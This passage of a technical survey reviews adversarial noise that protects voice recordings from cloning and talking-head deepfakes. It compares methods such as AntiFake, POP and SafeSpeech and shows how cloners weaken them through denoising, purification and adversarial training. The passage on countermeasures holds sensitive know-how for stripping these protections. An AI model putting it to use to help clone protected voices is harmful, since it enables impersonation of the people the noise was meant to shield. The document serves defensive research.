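The rate can exceed 100%. If the text has five words and the recogniser outputs seven, all wrong, it has made five substitutions and two additions, for a rate of 140%.

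Speaker similarity measures identity. It is the cosine of the angle between two speaker embeddings $e_1$ and $e_2$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{e_1\cdot e_2}{\|e_1\|_2\,\|e_2\|_2}$$

A value of 1 means the embeddings point the same way, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. A speaker verification system accepts a voice if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the system wrongly accepts strangers at the same rate as it wrongly rejects the real speaker, which is called the equal error rate.

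Mel-cepstral distortion measures the acoustic distance between two recordings. It stretches one in time to line up with the other, then compares the shapes of their spectra moment by moment. Identical recordings score zero.

Which direction counts as protection depends on whether the researchers measure the clone or the recording that the owner publishes:

| Measure | Protection has worked if the clone's score is | The published recording is still good if its score is |
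|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | High | Low |
| Similarity to the owner | Low | High |
| Mel-cepstral distortion from the owner's real speech | High | Low |

A protection can succeed on one measure and fail on another. For example, if a clone speaks clearly but in a stranger's voice, the protection has succeeded on speaker similarity, which is low, but failed on word error rate, which is also low.

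### Shifting the apparent speaker

The first protections aimed for exactly that outcome. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Your Voice*, reported the first known adversarial attack on voice conversion, which keeps the words of one recording but replaces the voice with someone else's. The method, known as AttackVC and formally published in 2021, perturbs the spectrogram of the recording $x$ that supplies the voice. Its most practical version works on the speaker encoder $E$ alone:

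$$\min_\delta\; \|E(x+\delta)-E(y)\|_2 \;-\; 0.1\,\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|_2, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The first term pulls the embedding towards that of $y$, a recording of another speaker, and the second pushes it away from the owner's. Two other versions also ran the rest of the conversion system, so they took longer. One compared the output spectrograms, and the other fed the output back into the speaker encoder.

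Huang and colleagues tested two zero-shot systems by asking listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same person. For the first system, listeners were certain in at least 70% of votes that the protected and original recordings had the same speaker, and in 41% to 58% that the converted speech came from someone else. For the second system, AutoVC, the figure for converted speech was 54% to 68%. But even without protection, listeners matched AutoVC's output to the original speaker in only about 27% of votes, so much of the protection's apparent success reflects poor cloning.

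AttackVC needs the cloner's speaker encoder or a close copy of it, and an owner rarely knows what the cloner will use. Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023), in *AntiFake*, therefore computed each perturbation on four different encoders at once. With $g$ for an encoder, $D$ for the distance between embeddings and $M$ for how audible the perturbation is, their basic objective is

$$\max_\delta\; D\big(g(x+\delta),\,g(x)\big) - \alpha M(\delta)$$

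Pushing the embedding as far as possible can make the clone silent or reduce it to whistling, which would alert the attacker. AntiFake therefore moves the embedding either by a set distance or toward that of another real speaker. Some encoders average over several segments of a recording, so a large shift in one segment can hide a lack of progress in another. To counter this, AntiFake weights each segment in inverse proportion to how far its embedding has moved. If two segments have moved by 1 and 3, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

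For the main test, Yu and colleagues selected 600 clones that had passed a speaker verification system and sounded like the victim. When they remade the clones from protected recordings, at least 98.5% failed verification. The table shows the share that failed for each cloning system and choice of encoders by the owner. ElevenLabs is a commercial service whose internal design is secret.

| Encoders used for protection | AdaptVC | SV2TTS | YourTTS | TorToiSe | ElevenLabs |
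|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN | 99.6% | 20.4% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| H/ASP | 5.6% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 13.6% |
| AdaIN, GE2E and H/ASP | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 24.6% | 90.6% |
| All four | 99.4% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.7% |

Each encoder alone protected almost perfectly against one of the four open systems and stopped no more than 21% of clones from any other. Three encoders together still failed against TorToiSe. Most of the high figures in the last row therefore come from including a suitable encoder for each system, and ElevenLabs is the only real test of protection against an unknown system. Protection against ElevenLabs was good, but adding encoders lowered the published recording's predicted quality from about 3.8 to 3.4 on a five-point scale.

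The shift also seems to change general features of the voice more reliably than it makes it sound like a chosen person. Only 13.6% of clones sounded like the target speaker. When the target had a different gender from the victim, 82.4% of clones took on the target's gender.

### Making recordings useless for training

Other protections carry over the error-minimising noise that makes photographs unlearnable. On images, the owner alternates between training a surrogate network and adjusting the noise, which would take a lot of computation for a large speech model. Zhang and Huang (2024), in *HiddenSpeaker*, kept only the second step, with the surrogate $g$ fixed:

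$$\min_\delta L\big(g(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the speaker's identity. The method limited each change to 0.005 and added two terms to the loss, one for changes to the spectrogram and one for lost intelligibility. Computing the noise took about 70 milliseconds per recording, not counting this refinement for sound quality.

HiddenSpeaker protects recordings from being used to train speaker verification models, not voice cloners. On a collection of celebrity interviews and other real-world speech, it raised the equal error rates of four models from around 5% to between 22% and 29%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the models still learned something. Zhang and Huang protected every recording in the training set. One person who protects their recordings among thousands who don't can't count on the same effect, because face verification networks learned to compare protected faces by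 training on photographs of unprotected people.

The "pivotal objective" method, POP, applies the idea to speech synthesis. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection*, started from the observation that speech generators train on several losses at once, and that these differ from model to model. Some can't respond to the noise at all, such as the loss for how long each sound should last, which doesn't depend on the waveform. But generators normally have a reconstruction loss, which compares the generated speech with the real recording. POP lowers only that one:

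$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\; \big\|\text{mel}(x)-\text{mel}\big(G(x+\delta,\,\text{text})\big)\big\|_1$$

$G$ is the generator, mel computes the mel-spectrogram, and the outer bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. PGD adjusts the noise for 200 steps. The recording then looks like data the model has already learned, as with photographs.

The main test used MB-iSTFT-VITS, a text-to-speech model fine-tuned on recordings of 50 audiobook readers. Real speech from the same collection had a word error rate of 14.0%.

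| Training recordings | Clone's word error rate | Clone's mel-cepstral distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 21.9% | 5.83 |
| Random noise | 32.6% | 6.02 |
| Ordinary error-minimising noise | 99.7% | 11.46 |
| POP | 127.3% | 13.65 |

Listeners rated the clones at 0.18 out of 5 with POP and 4.50 without it. The noise also worked, though less well, on GlowTTS, a model with a different design. Noise generated using MB-iSTFT-VITS raised GlowTTS's word error rate from about 31% to between 76% and 81%, depending on the vocoder.

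These models normally train on short pieces taken at random from each recording. To save time, Zhang and colleagues added noise to one fixed piece for the VITS models and trained them on that same piece. When they used random pieces instead, with a single speaker, POP's word error rate dropped from 109.6% to 63.0%, compared with 26.6% for unprotected recordings. Adding noise to the whole recording raised it to 89.9%, but took 7.1 seconds per recording instead of 1.9. The 109.6% figure is therefore too high for ordinary training, though the protection was still substantial.

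Zhang and colleagues object that protections such as AntiFake leave the attacker with clear, usable speech, which can still deceive people who don't know the voice's owner. That is true, but an attacker who needs only some convincing voice can get one elsewhere, and the owner has still avoided impersonation. An attacker who gets an unusable clone can also tell that something is wrong with the recordings, a drawback AntiFake tries to avoid. The more important difference is when each method acts. *RVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of voice cloning, describes POP as targeting the training stage, but an owner who fears zero-shot cloning needs noise that works without any training. *SafeSpeech*, the 2025 system from Zhang and colleagues, also uses a surrogate speech model to generate its noise.

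### What people can hear

A numerical limit on a perturbation's size poorly predicts how audible it will be. POP's limit is 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. If a loud vowel reaches 0.3, noise at the limit is a tenth as large and may go unnoticed. In a pause where the background is 0.003, the same noise is ten times as large as the background. People also hear some frequencies much better than others, so two perturbations of equal size can sound very different.

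In *MUTE*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared protections against fake video. They had to give the methods different perturbation limits to make the protected recordings sound about equally good. One earlier attack with a limit of 0.01 scored 2.52 on PESQ, a standard estimate of how good speech sounds to people. MUTE got the same score with a limit of 0.004.

AntiFake penalises noise more heavily at the frequencies where hearing is most sensitive, and also considers how loud the noise is relative to the speech. Other methods model masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one close to it in frequency or time. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) computes a masking threshold $\theta_x(f)$ for each of $F$ frequencies in the original speech, and adds this penalty to the loss:

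$$\frac1F\sum_{f=1}^{F}\max\big(0,\;p_\delta(f)-\theta_x(f)\big)$$

Here $p_\delta(f)$ is the noise's strength at that frequency, in decibels. If the threshold is 40, noise at 35 adds no penalty and noise at 46 adds a penalty of 6. The method also limits the noise's overall size. It measures size as the square root of the sum of squares because earlier work found that this tracks human perception better than comparable measures.

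A penalty must be weighed against the protection objective, so the owner has to find a weight that balances them. Xu's method, Silence-the-Mimic, turns the masking threshold into a hard limit. After each step, it clips the perturbed spectrogram, much as PGD clips pixel values. Where the original sound is too quiet to hear, the perturbed sound can rise only to the threshold. Audible parts can change by up to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, so the noise is not strictly inaudible, even according to the masking model.

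Sang and Liu (2025), in *SceneGuard*, question whether protection has to be inaudible at all. They argue that numerical limits and rough masking rules guarantee neither silence nor lasting protection, while listeners readily accept traffic noise in a recording from a street. SceneGuard adds a real background recording $n(t)$ that suits the scene:

$$x'(t) = x(t) + \gamma\,m(t)\,n(t)$$

To lower the speaker similarity between $x'$ and $x$, it adjusts the noise's overall strength $\gamma$ and the mask $m(t)$, which ranges from 0 to 1 and controls when the noise is present. The speech remains 10 to 100 times as powerful as the noise.

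The evidence that this prevents cloning is weak. Sang and Liu report a similarity of 0.945 as evidence of protection against training, but that figure compares the protected recordings with the clean ones, and they didn't fully train a speech model on either. Random noise of comparable strength gave 0.965. Kim and colleagues, using the same type of speaker encoder, count two voices as different only at 0.25 or below. In a zero-shot test that did produce clones, SceneGuard reduced the cloning success rate from 20.0% to 13.3%, but it also lowered the recording's PESQ score to 2.03, below the 3.0 that Sang and Liu treat as good quality.

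*ClearMask* (2025) avoids additive noise in another way. It modifies parts of the mel-spectrogram, alters the style of the audio and adds artificial reverberation.

### Faster protection

AntiFake took an average of 197 seconds to protect a clip a few seconds long, which is slow for anyone with hours of recordings. Some methods save time by reusing a perturbation. *CloneShield* (2025) computes one for a whole group of recordings, and *FreeTalk* (2025) computes a short pattern for each speaker and repeats it to fit a recording of any length. ClearMask's live mode applies a general filter and reverberation to streaming speech within milliseconds.

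Silence-the-Mimic, from October 2026, still computes a new perturbation for every recording but needs only 80 steps. Xu compared it with AntiFake on the same processor, running AntiFake for its standard 1,000 steps. The percentages are the share of clones that one speaker verification system rejected.

| Cloning system | Rejected, Silence-the-Mimic | Rejected, AntiFake | Time, Silence-the-Mimic | Time, AntiFake |
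|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS | 95.4% | 72.6% | 1.0 s | 38.3 s |
| FreeVC | 98.8% | 77.2% | 2.0 s | 43.4 s |
| QuickVC | 99.6% | 51.2% | 1.8 s | 42.6 s |
| TriAAN-VC | 65.6% | 67.2% | 4.0 s | 57.5 s |

Xu reports the largest speed-up, 45.3 times, over another method, VoiceGuard. When AntiFake also ran for 80 steps, Silence-the-Mimic was only 1.6 times as fast on average, so most of the time saved over AntiFake comes from taking fewer steps. The rejection rates also depend on how much noise each method is allowed to add. Xu had adjusted AntiFake's settings to preserve sound quality. With a different setting, AntiFake stopped 95.0% of the FreeVC clones, but the recording's predicted quality fell to 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.80 for Silence-the-Mimic.

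Both methods had access to the speaker encoder of the system under test. On ElevenLabs, where neither had access, 81.8% of clones were rejected with AntiFake and 71.5% with Silence-the-Mimic. Speech protected with Silence-the-Mimic again sounded much better, scoring 2.47 on PESQ compared with 1.22 for AntiFake. Silence-the-Mimic's advantage in protection therefore seems to depend on access to the cloner's encoder, while its advantages in speed and sound quality are more general.

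### Talking-head video

Attackers can also use a recording to make a fake video, using a talking-head system that animates a single portrait so that the face appears to speak the recorded words. The attacker may use the victim's real speech, so hiding the speaker's identity doesn't help. The protection has to prevent the system from matching the lip movements to the sound.

*SyncBreaker*, from April 2026, perturbs both the portrait and the recording. MUTE, from November, perturbs only the recording. It limits the perturbation to 0.004 and runs 200 PGD steps on one talking-head model. The first 20 steps disturb the model's attention map, which links the sound to regions of the face. The rest push the model's internal representation of the sound away from the original. They do this separately for each of the 25 video frames per second, because changes in different frames could cancel out if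 averaged over the whole recording.

Kim and colleagues measured protection with a lip-synchronisation score, where lower is better. On the model used to make the noise, MUTE reduced the score from 5.66 to 1.33, while the best earlier audio method they tested left it well above 1.33. The noise worked almost as well on a closely related model, reducing the score from 5.69 to 1.40. On three models with different designs, the drop was much smaller, for example from 6.39 to 4.70 on SadTalker. As with AntiFake's single encoders, protection was strongest where the attacker's model resembled the owner's.

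An attacker could avoid the damaged timing by cloning the voice and generating fresh speech for the video, so MUTE has an optional term that also shifts the speaker's identity. With this term at a low weight, 43.9% of clones made with Chatterbox, a speech generator not used in making the noise, no longer matched the victim, compared with 4.5% of clones made from unprotected recordings. The term raised the lip-synchronisation score on the original video model from 1.33 to 1.50. Ten times the weight, with the noise kept within the same small limit, raised the share of mismatched clones to 52.7% and the score to 2.22, so stronger protection of the voice left the video better synchronised.

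## 2025 and 2026: adversarial training against protected speech

A cloner who fine-tunes a speech model on protected recordings can try to overcome the protective noise with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *SafeSpeech*, which appears to be the only voice protection with detailed published results against adversarial training. The clones became somewhat clearer, but adversarial training undid far less of the protection than it does on photographs. The test was small, and its attack may have been weak.

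### The SafeSpeech objective

POP, the same group's earlier method, makes a recording look already learned by bringing the generator's output close to it. Clones trained on such recordings were unclear, but an attentive listener could still make out some of the speech. SafeSpeech therefore also pushes the generator towards producing noise. Let $x'=x+\delta$ be the protected recording, $g$ the speech that a surrogate model generates from $x'$ and its text, $m$ the mel-spectrogram and $z$ random noise. The owner solves

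$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\rho_u}\; \|m(x')-m(g)\|_1 + 10\Big(D_{\text{KL}}\big(m(g),m(z)\big)+\|m(g)-m(z)\|_1\Big) + 0.05\,P(x',x)$$

The first term is much like POP's. The terms in large brackets measure how far the generated speech is from random noise, using absolute differences and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which compares two distributions. $P$ penalises changes that people would notice, measured by lost intelligibility and differences between the two spectrograms.

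The surrogate is BERT-VITS2, a text-to-speech model that uses a language model to help interpret the text. With the first term alone, its clones had a word error rate of about 82%. Adding the noise terms raised this to 99.6% in the main test.

Fu and colleagues' objective for robust noise on photographs includes a trainer who adds perturbations of their own, but SafeSpeech's objective doesn't. If SafeSpeech survives adversarial training, it must be for another reason.

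### Protection before any countermeasure

The main test used 134 clips, about ten minutes in total, from one woman's audiobook recordings. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five speech models on 80% of the clips and tested them on the rest. The noise came from BERT-VITS2 at a defensive radius of 8/255, so the results on the other four models show how well it transfers.

| Speech model | Word error, unprotected | Word error, protected | Similarity, unprotected | Similarity, protected |
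|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-VITS2 | 24.0% | 99.6% | 0.604 | 0.204 |
| StyleTTS 2 | 23.5% | 57.7% | 0.587 | −0.011 |
| MB-iSTFT-VITS | 21.3% | 94.7% | 0.668 | 0.172 |
| VITS | 20.2% | 93.3% | 0.652 | 0.178 |
| GlowTTS | 30.7% | 102.4% | 0.466 | 0.081 |

BERT-VITS2's word error rate of 99.6% means that the model learned to produce almost no intelligible speech. The rate was 100% before fine-tuning because the model's published parameters don't load completely into a single-speaker version.

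Eighty listeners rated clones from unprotected recordings at 4.68 out of 5 and clones from protected ones at 1.07. They rated the protected recordings themselves at 3.19 for naturalness, so the noise was audible but acceptable to most people. The main figures may come from noise made without the penalty $P$. In a separate test with the penalty at its recommended weight, BERT-VITS2 had a word error rate of 84.7% and a similarity of 0.223.

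Protection was weaker on a second collection, which had 18 speakers and shorter sentences. StyleTTS 2 still produced clear speech from the protected recordings in that collection, with a word error rate of 17.0% and a similarity of 0.267.

### Adversarial training on the protected recordings

For the adversarial-training test, Zhang and colleagues assumed a cloner who knows the objective the owner minimized. The cloner perturbs each protected recording to raise that objective as far as possible, then fine-tunes BERT-VITS2 on the perturbed recordings.

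| Training radius | Word error, defensive radius 8/255 | Similarity, defensive radius 8/255 | Word error, defensive radius 4/255 | Similarity, defensive radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 99.6% | 0.204 | 76.1% | 0.302 |
| 2/255 | 92.9% | 0.214 | 55.6% | 0.292 |
| 4/255 | 99.1% | 0.147 | 55.1% | 0.315 |
| 8/255 | 82.5% | 0.188 | 68.5% | 0.246 |
| 10/255 | 94.6% | 0.198 | 80.7% | 0.225 |
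| 12/255 | 107.8% | 0.220 | 84.6% | 0.243 |
| 16/255 | 113.2% | 0.193 | 94.9% | 0.237 |

Against the stronger noise, the cloner did best with a training radius equal to the defensive one. Word error fell to 82.5%, which recovered less than a quarter of the clarity lost to the noise. The starting rate is 97.1% in the article's text but 99.6% in its tables, so the improvement is either 15 or 17 percentage points. Larger radii made the clones worse again.

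Adversarial training overcame the fainter protective noise more easily. Even training at 2/255, half the defensive radius, cut word error from 76.1% to 55.6%. Mel-cepstral distortion, the acoustic distance from the speaker's real voice, showed a larger improvement, but speaker similarity barely changed. Training at 4/255 reduced the distortion from 10.9 to 6.6, compared with 5.2 for clones from unprotected recordings, so it undid about three quarters of the damage on that measure.

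Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacker still can't clone the voice, whether the defensive radius or the training radius is larger. They count a voice as cloned when similarity exceeds 0.25. By that criterion, their conclusion holds on average for the stronger noise but not the fainter noise. With the fainter noise, which had a defensive radius of 4/255, similarity was 0.302 before any adversarial training, so the protection had already failed. Training at 4/255 raised similarity slightly, to 0.315.

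These clones were still poor. Their average similarity of 0.302 was about half the 0.604 of a clone from unprotected speech, and a recogniser got more than half the words wrong. They are probably a greater risk to automatic voice checks than to people listening on the phone. The average also doesn't show how many individual clips passed the threshold, a share that Zhang and colleagues report for some tests but not for this one.

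### How strong the test was

The results come from one speaker and about 27 test clips, or perhaps 300 words, so a single clip of gibberish from the model can shift the word error rate by several points. With the stronger noise, word error varied unevenly across successive training radii, at 92.9%, 99.1%, 82.5% and 94.6%. Zhang and colleagues give one result per setting and no margin of error, so the best result for the cloner could be partly luck.

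The description also leaves out whether the researchers recomputed the perturbations as the model changed. If they kept one perturbation per recording, the model could learn it as a fixed pattern, as in Fowl and colleagues' tests on photographs. The procedure would then be closer to adding a second layer of noise than to adversarial training.

Their cloner also raised the owner's objective rather than the speech model's own training loss. That objective puts most of its weight on making the output resemble noise. A perturbation that makes the output less noise-like may help the cloner, but it isn't necessarily the hardest one for the model to handle. A stronger test would try both objectives, with new perturbations in every round.

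There is no result for adversarial training on unprotected speech either, so the cloner's own perturbations could have caused some of the 82.5% word error. Fu and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for photographs.

Zhang and colleagues' results for random noise suggest that this damage is substantial at large radii. Adding random noise of 16/255 to clean recordings raised word error from 25.1% to 43.1% and lowered similarity from 0.625 to 0.433. Perturbations chosen to raise a loss could easily do more harm. The 113.2% word error at a training radius of 16/255 is therefore poor evidence that the protection withstands a stronger attacker, since the attacker's own perturbations may have ruined the recordings.

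### Why speech recovers less than photographs

Adversarial training at half the defensive radius reversed most of the effect of ordinary error-minimising noise on photographs. *SafeSpeech* uses the same general kind of noise, but adversarial training did not produce a comparable reversal.

One likely reason is that a classifier and a speech generator have different training targets. A photograph of a dog is still labeled "dog" after any small perturbation, but a speech generator has to reproduce the recording itself, so any noise in the recording is also in the target.

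Suppose the owner's noise raised one value in a recording's spectrogram from 2.0 to 2.6. The trainer can move it by up to 0.6 either way, so the perturbed value lies between 2.0 and 3.2. A classifier can learn to output "dog" across that whole range. But a generator must output one value for this piece of text, and it gets the smallest worst-case error by outputting the middle of the range, 2.6, so it learns the owner's noise.

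Tao and colleagues' theorem still holds in this example:

$$|2.6-2.0| \;\le\; \max_{|\delta|\le 0.6}\,\big|2.6-(2.6+\delta)\big| = 0.6$$

The error on the original is no greater than the worst-case error, as the theorem guarantees. But the generator can't bring the worst-case error below 0.6, because the target changes with the perturbation, so the guarantee is of little use. If the trainer perturbs only the model's input and keeps the protected recording as the target, the theorem doesn't apply to reproducing the original. A real generator learns from many recordings and may average out some of the noise, so this example exaggerates the difficulty, but it does show why a method that works for classifiers can't simply be applied to generators.

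The generator's moving target, or a weak attack, explains the difference better than the way the owner makes the noise. *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes one explanation for why ordinary error-minimising noise fails against adversarial training on images. The surrogate has had only standard training, so the noise exploits brittle features that an adversarially trained network ignores. SafeSpeech's surrogate has had no adversarial training either, so on that account its noise should also be fragile.

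The amount of data probably also matters. The image networks trained on 50,000 photographs, while the speech model trained on about 107 short clips. Extra data was one of the most reliable ways to improve adversarial training on images, but someone cloning a voice usually can't get more recordings of the same person.

Training on other people's recordings can make a protected speaker's clone clearer, but not more like the speaker, because a model can learn a particular voice only from that person's recordings. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT-VITS2 on five speakers, one of them protected. The protected speaker's clone had a word error rate of 108.3% and a similarity of 0.221, compared with 16.5% and 0.686 for the other four. When they then fine-tuned the model on five new unprotected speakers, the protected speaker's word error rate fell to 37.1%, but similarity also fell, to 0.126.

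This differs from the partly protected photograph collections, where a network could recognise a protected dog after learning from clean photographs of other dogs. The closer comparison for speech would be one person with a mix of protected and clean recordings, which anyone who recently started protecting their voice probably has. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that mix.

### Denoising did more than adversarial training

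A cloner can also try to clean the recordings before standard training. Zhang and colleagues tried several methods on the main speaker, with the noise at 8/255. These included spectral gating, a traditional way of suppressing quiet background sound; DEMUCS, a neural network that separates speech from noise; and AudioPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations.

| Countermeasure | Clone's word error rate | Clone's similarity |
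|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 0.204 |
| MP3 compression | 93.5% | 0.261 |
| AudioPure | 85.7% | 0.227 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 82.5% | 0.188 |
| Spectral gating | 69.3% | 0.233 |
| DEMUCS | 57.3% | 0.284 |
| Unprotected recordings | 24.0% | 0.604 |

DEMUCS recovered more than half of the lost clarity, well over twice as much as adversarial training. It also raised similarity above 0.25, the threshold Zhang and colleagues use. They describe the resulting speech as dissimilar to the original, which contradicts that threshold, though the clone is again much worse than one made from unprotected recordings. They suggest that denoising removes some of the speaker's characteristics along with the noise.

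Sang and Liu cite this result as evidence that faint protective noise is fragile, and say that denoising reduced the protection by up to 42%. They give that figure for the rise in similarity from 0.204 to 0.284, but that rise is 39%. The 42% matches the fall in word error, from 99.6% to 57.3%. Neither percentage measures how close the clone came to one made from unprotected speech. By that measure, denoising recovered 56% of the clarity lost to protection but only 20% of the similarity.

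### Disagreement over removing perturbations

Two larger studies of zero-shot cloning seem to disagree about how much protection survives this kind of cleaning. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker could overcome most of the protection, while the 2026 benchmark *RVCBench* concludes that "naive denoising is generally insufficient".

Fan and colleagues tested three protections against six cloning systems. Each protection shifts the apparent speaker. They started with 739 clones made from clean speech, each accepted by at least one of two speaker verification systems. They remade these clones from protected recordings, with and without purification, which is meant to remove adversarial perturbations. The table gives the share that one of the two verification systems accepted.

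| Protection | No purification | AudioPure | Fan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15.2% | 40.1% | 66.0% |
| AttackVC | 10.8% | 73.4% | 75.0% |
| VoiceGuard | 3.6% | 65.6% | 72.3% |

Across all tests, this system accepted 59.7% of clones made from recordings purified with AudioPure and 71.1% of those made from recordings purified with the new method. The second verification system accepted 81.8% with the new method. Twenty listeners also judged that clones made from purified recordings sounded closer to the real speaker than clones made from protected recordings.

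Purification doesn't always help an attacker. Against AntiFake, one earlier method reduced acceptance from 15.2% to 3.7%, because it damaged the voice more than it helped. Fan and colleagues found that existing purifiers made different speakers' embeddings more alike and muffled the speech. Their method adds a second model after purification, which uses the spoken words as a guide to restoring the voice. The words are a reliable guide because noise that hides the speaker's identity leaves them largely intact.

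They also gave the owner full knowledge of the purifier, including its gradients, and let the owner design new noise against it. Verification still accepted more than 80% of the clones in this test, which used AttackVC and one cloning system. However, the owner had to use approximate gradients because the purifier runs through a long chain of computations. Such chains can mask gradients, so a better search might find noise that survives the purifier.

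*RVCBench* tested 18 openly available cloning models on recordings with noise from SPEC, the part of SafeSpeech's objective without the perceptual penalty. After the recordings were cleaned with DEMUCS, most models still produced clones of lower quality and similarity than they did from clean speech. For some models, the cleaning slightly improved the clones.

These results are compatible. *RVCBench* used a general-purpose denoiser on noise designed to spoil training, while the highest figures in *De-AntiFake* come from a purifier designed for voice cloning and tested on noise that shifts identity. The two studies also use different standards of success. *RVCBench* compares each clone with one from clean speech, whereas Fan and colleagues test whether it passes verification. A clone can pass verification and still fall well short of one from clean speech. The DEMUCS result in *SafeSpeech*,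 for example, is a similarity of 0.284, which is above the threshold but less than half the unprotected figure. The verification result matters more to an owner worried about impersonation, because an imperfect clone can still be accepted.

Neither study tested adversarial training. Fan and colleagues also didn't test SafeSpeech, so their 71.1% can't be assumed to hold for noise made to prevent fine-tuning.

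### Cleaning models that train on attacks

A cloner can also apply adversarial training to a cleaning model by training it on perturbed recordings. If that model has learned to deal with the noise, the cloner doesn't have to train the voice generator adversarially.

Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, compared such a model with more general ones. They studied re-identification rather than cloning. Someone releases speech in a disguised voice, and an attacker tries to identify the speaker by putting known recordings through the same disguise and comparing the results with the released speech. The speaker protects the known recordings with noise that makes the disguising system produce garbled speech.

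Without this noise, the stronger of two attackers had an equal error rate of 14.3%, where 50% would mean guessing. With noise at the largest of three fixed limits, the rate was 44.5%. AudioPure brought it down to between 20% and 22%, so some protection remained. A purifier called DAP, whose diffusion model was trained on speech containing adversarial perturbations, removed almost all of the protection at each of the three limits. This is only one comparison, and the purifiers differ in other ways, but it fits the pattern in images and text, where training on attacks helps more than training on ordinary noise.

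Panariello and colleagues argue that the protection is still worthwhile because attackers must use computation to purify the speech. This matters to an attacker who wants to process thousands of people's recordings, but much less to one with a single target, or once a trained purifier is available to everyone.

*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) shows that hidden perturbations can make four leading denoisers output unintelligible speech. Larger models were hardly more robust. One denoiser resisted better, but only because it masked the gradients used to craft the attack. Owners of protected speech could therefore design noise to disrupt both the voice-cloning model and the denoiser used to remove the protection, provided they can guess which denoiser the attacker will use.

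No cleaning method was best in every test. DEMUCS beat AudioPure by a wide margin in *SafeSpeech*. In the 2026 study of speech tokenizers by Zhang and colleagues, perturbations aimed at the meaning of speech raised one recogniser's word error rate from 1.4% on clean speech to 103.9%. A neural denoiser reduced it to 42.9% and AudioPure to 21.6%. A protection that survives one cleaning method may fail against another, so tests against a few countermeasures are weak evidence of how it would perform against others.

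### Few other tests on voices and music

Researchers have tested most voice protections against audio processing, not against changes in how the model trains. Zhang and colleagues' paper on POP discusses adaptive attackers who use noise reduction, filters and an "adversarial defender", which transforms the audio to disrupt adversarial examples and is not a form of adversarial training. Sang and Liu tested SceneGuard against compression, denoising, filtering and downsampling.

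Similar protections are being developed for music. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes HarmonyCloak, which applies error-minimising noise to instrumental music. The noise lowers a music generator's loss in predicting each moment from the preceding ones. MusicShield aims to stop models from editing a piece as well as learning from it. *My Music My Choice* protects singing voices. Its protected vocals scored 0.944 for intelligibility on a scale from 0 to 1, and the clones made from them scored 0.558.

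A music generator, like a speech synthesizer, has to reproduce its training data, so if the moving target explains the weak recovery on speech, adversarial training should also work poorly on music protected by these methods. There seem to be no published results that would settle this. A good start would be to repeat the SafeSpeech test with more speakers, fresh perturbations in each round and a comparison on unprotected recordings.

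### When robust speech models weaken protection

Developers have ordinary reasons to make speech models robust. People record themselves in cars and kitchens, phone lines distort voices, and a bank's verification system should resist someone who adds noise to pass as a customer. A speaker encoder $E$ is robust at a recording $x$ if

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|_2$$

is small. Protections such as AttackVC and AntiFake need a perturbation that makes this same distance large. If the encoder in a cloning system were robust at the owner's defensive radius, no noise within that radius could hide the speaker from it.

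Anyone who downloaded such a system could use it for zero-shot cloning without training it. Its developer may have made it robust for reasons unrelated to protected voices.

Zhisheng Zhang, the first author of both *SafeSpeech* and the tokenizer study, has worked on both sides of this conflict. Like a tool for removing protective noise, the robust tokenizer learns to turn perturbed speech back into clean speech. After the tokenizer was fine-tuned on attacked speech, its output scored 0.903 for intelligibility on attacked recordings, compared with 0.945 on clean ones. Speech generators such as CosyVoice already use tokenizers to process speech.

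This tokenizer may not defeat voice protection, because it was trained to preserve words rather than the speaker's identity, and it wasn't tested on protected voices. But a developer could use the same training method with a loss that preserves identity.

*RVCBench* recommends something close to this. It finds that protective noise disrupts current cloning models, and it urges developers to treat robustness as a main design goal and to include "perturbation-aware speaker representations". The stated aim is to make voice cloning more reliable for uses such as dubbing and personal speech interfaces, but the same improvement would make protected recordings easier to clone.

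Current models haven't reached that point. With ordinary background noise in the sample recording, about half of the 18 models in *RVCBench* showed no significant change in word error. But SafeSpeech's noise disrupted most of them, so their robustness to ordinary noise doesn't extend to noise chosen to cause errors. Training on that kind of noise is the obvious next step for a developer who wants reliable cloning, and people who have already published protected recordings would have no way to respond.
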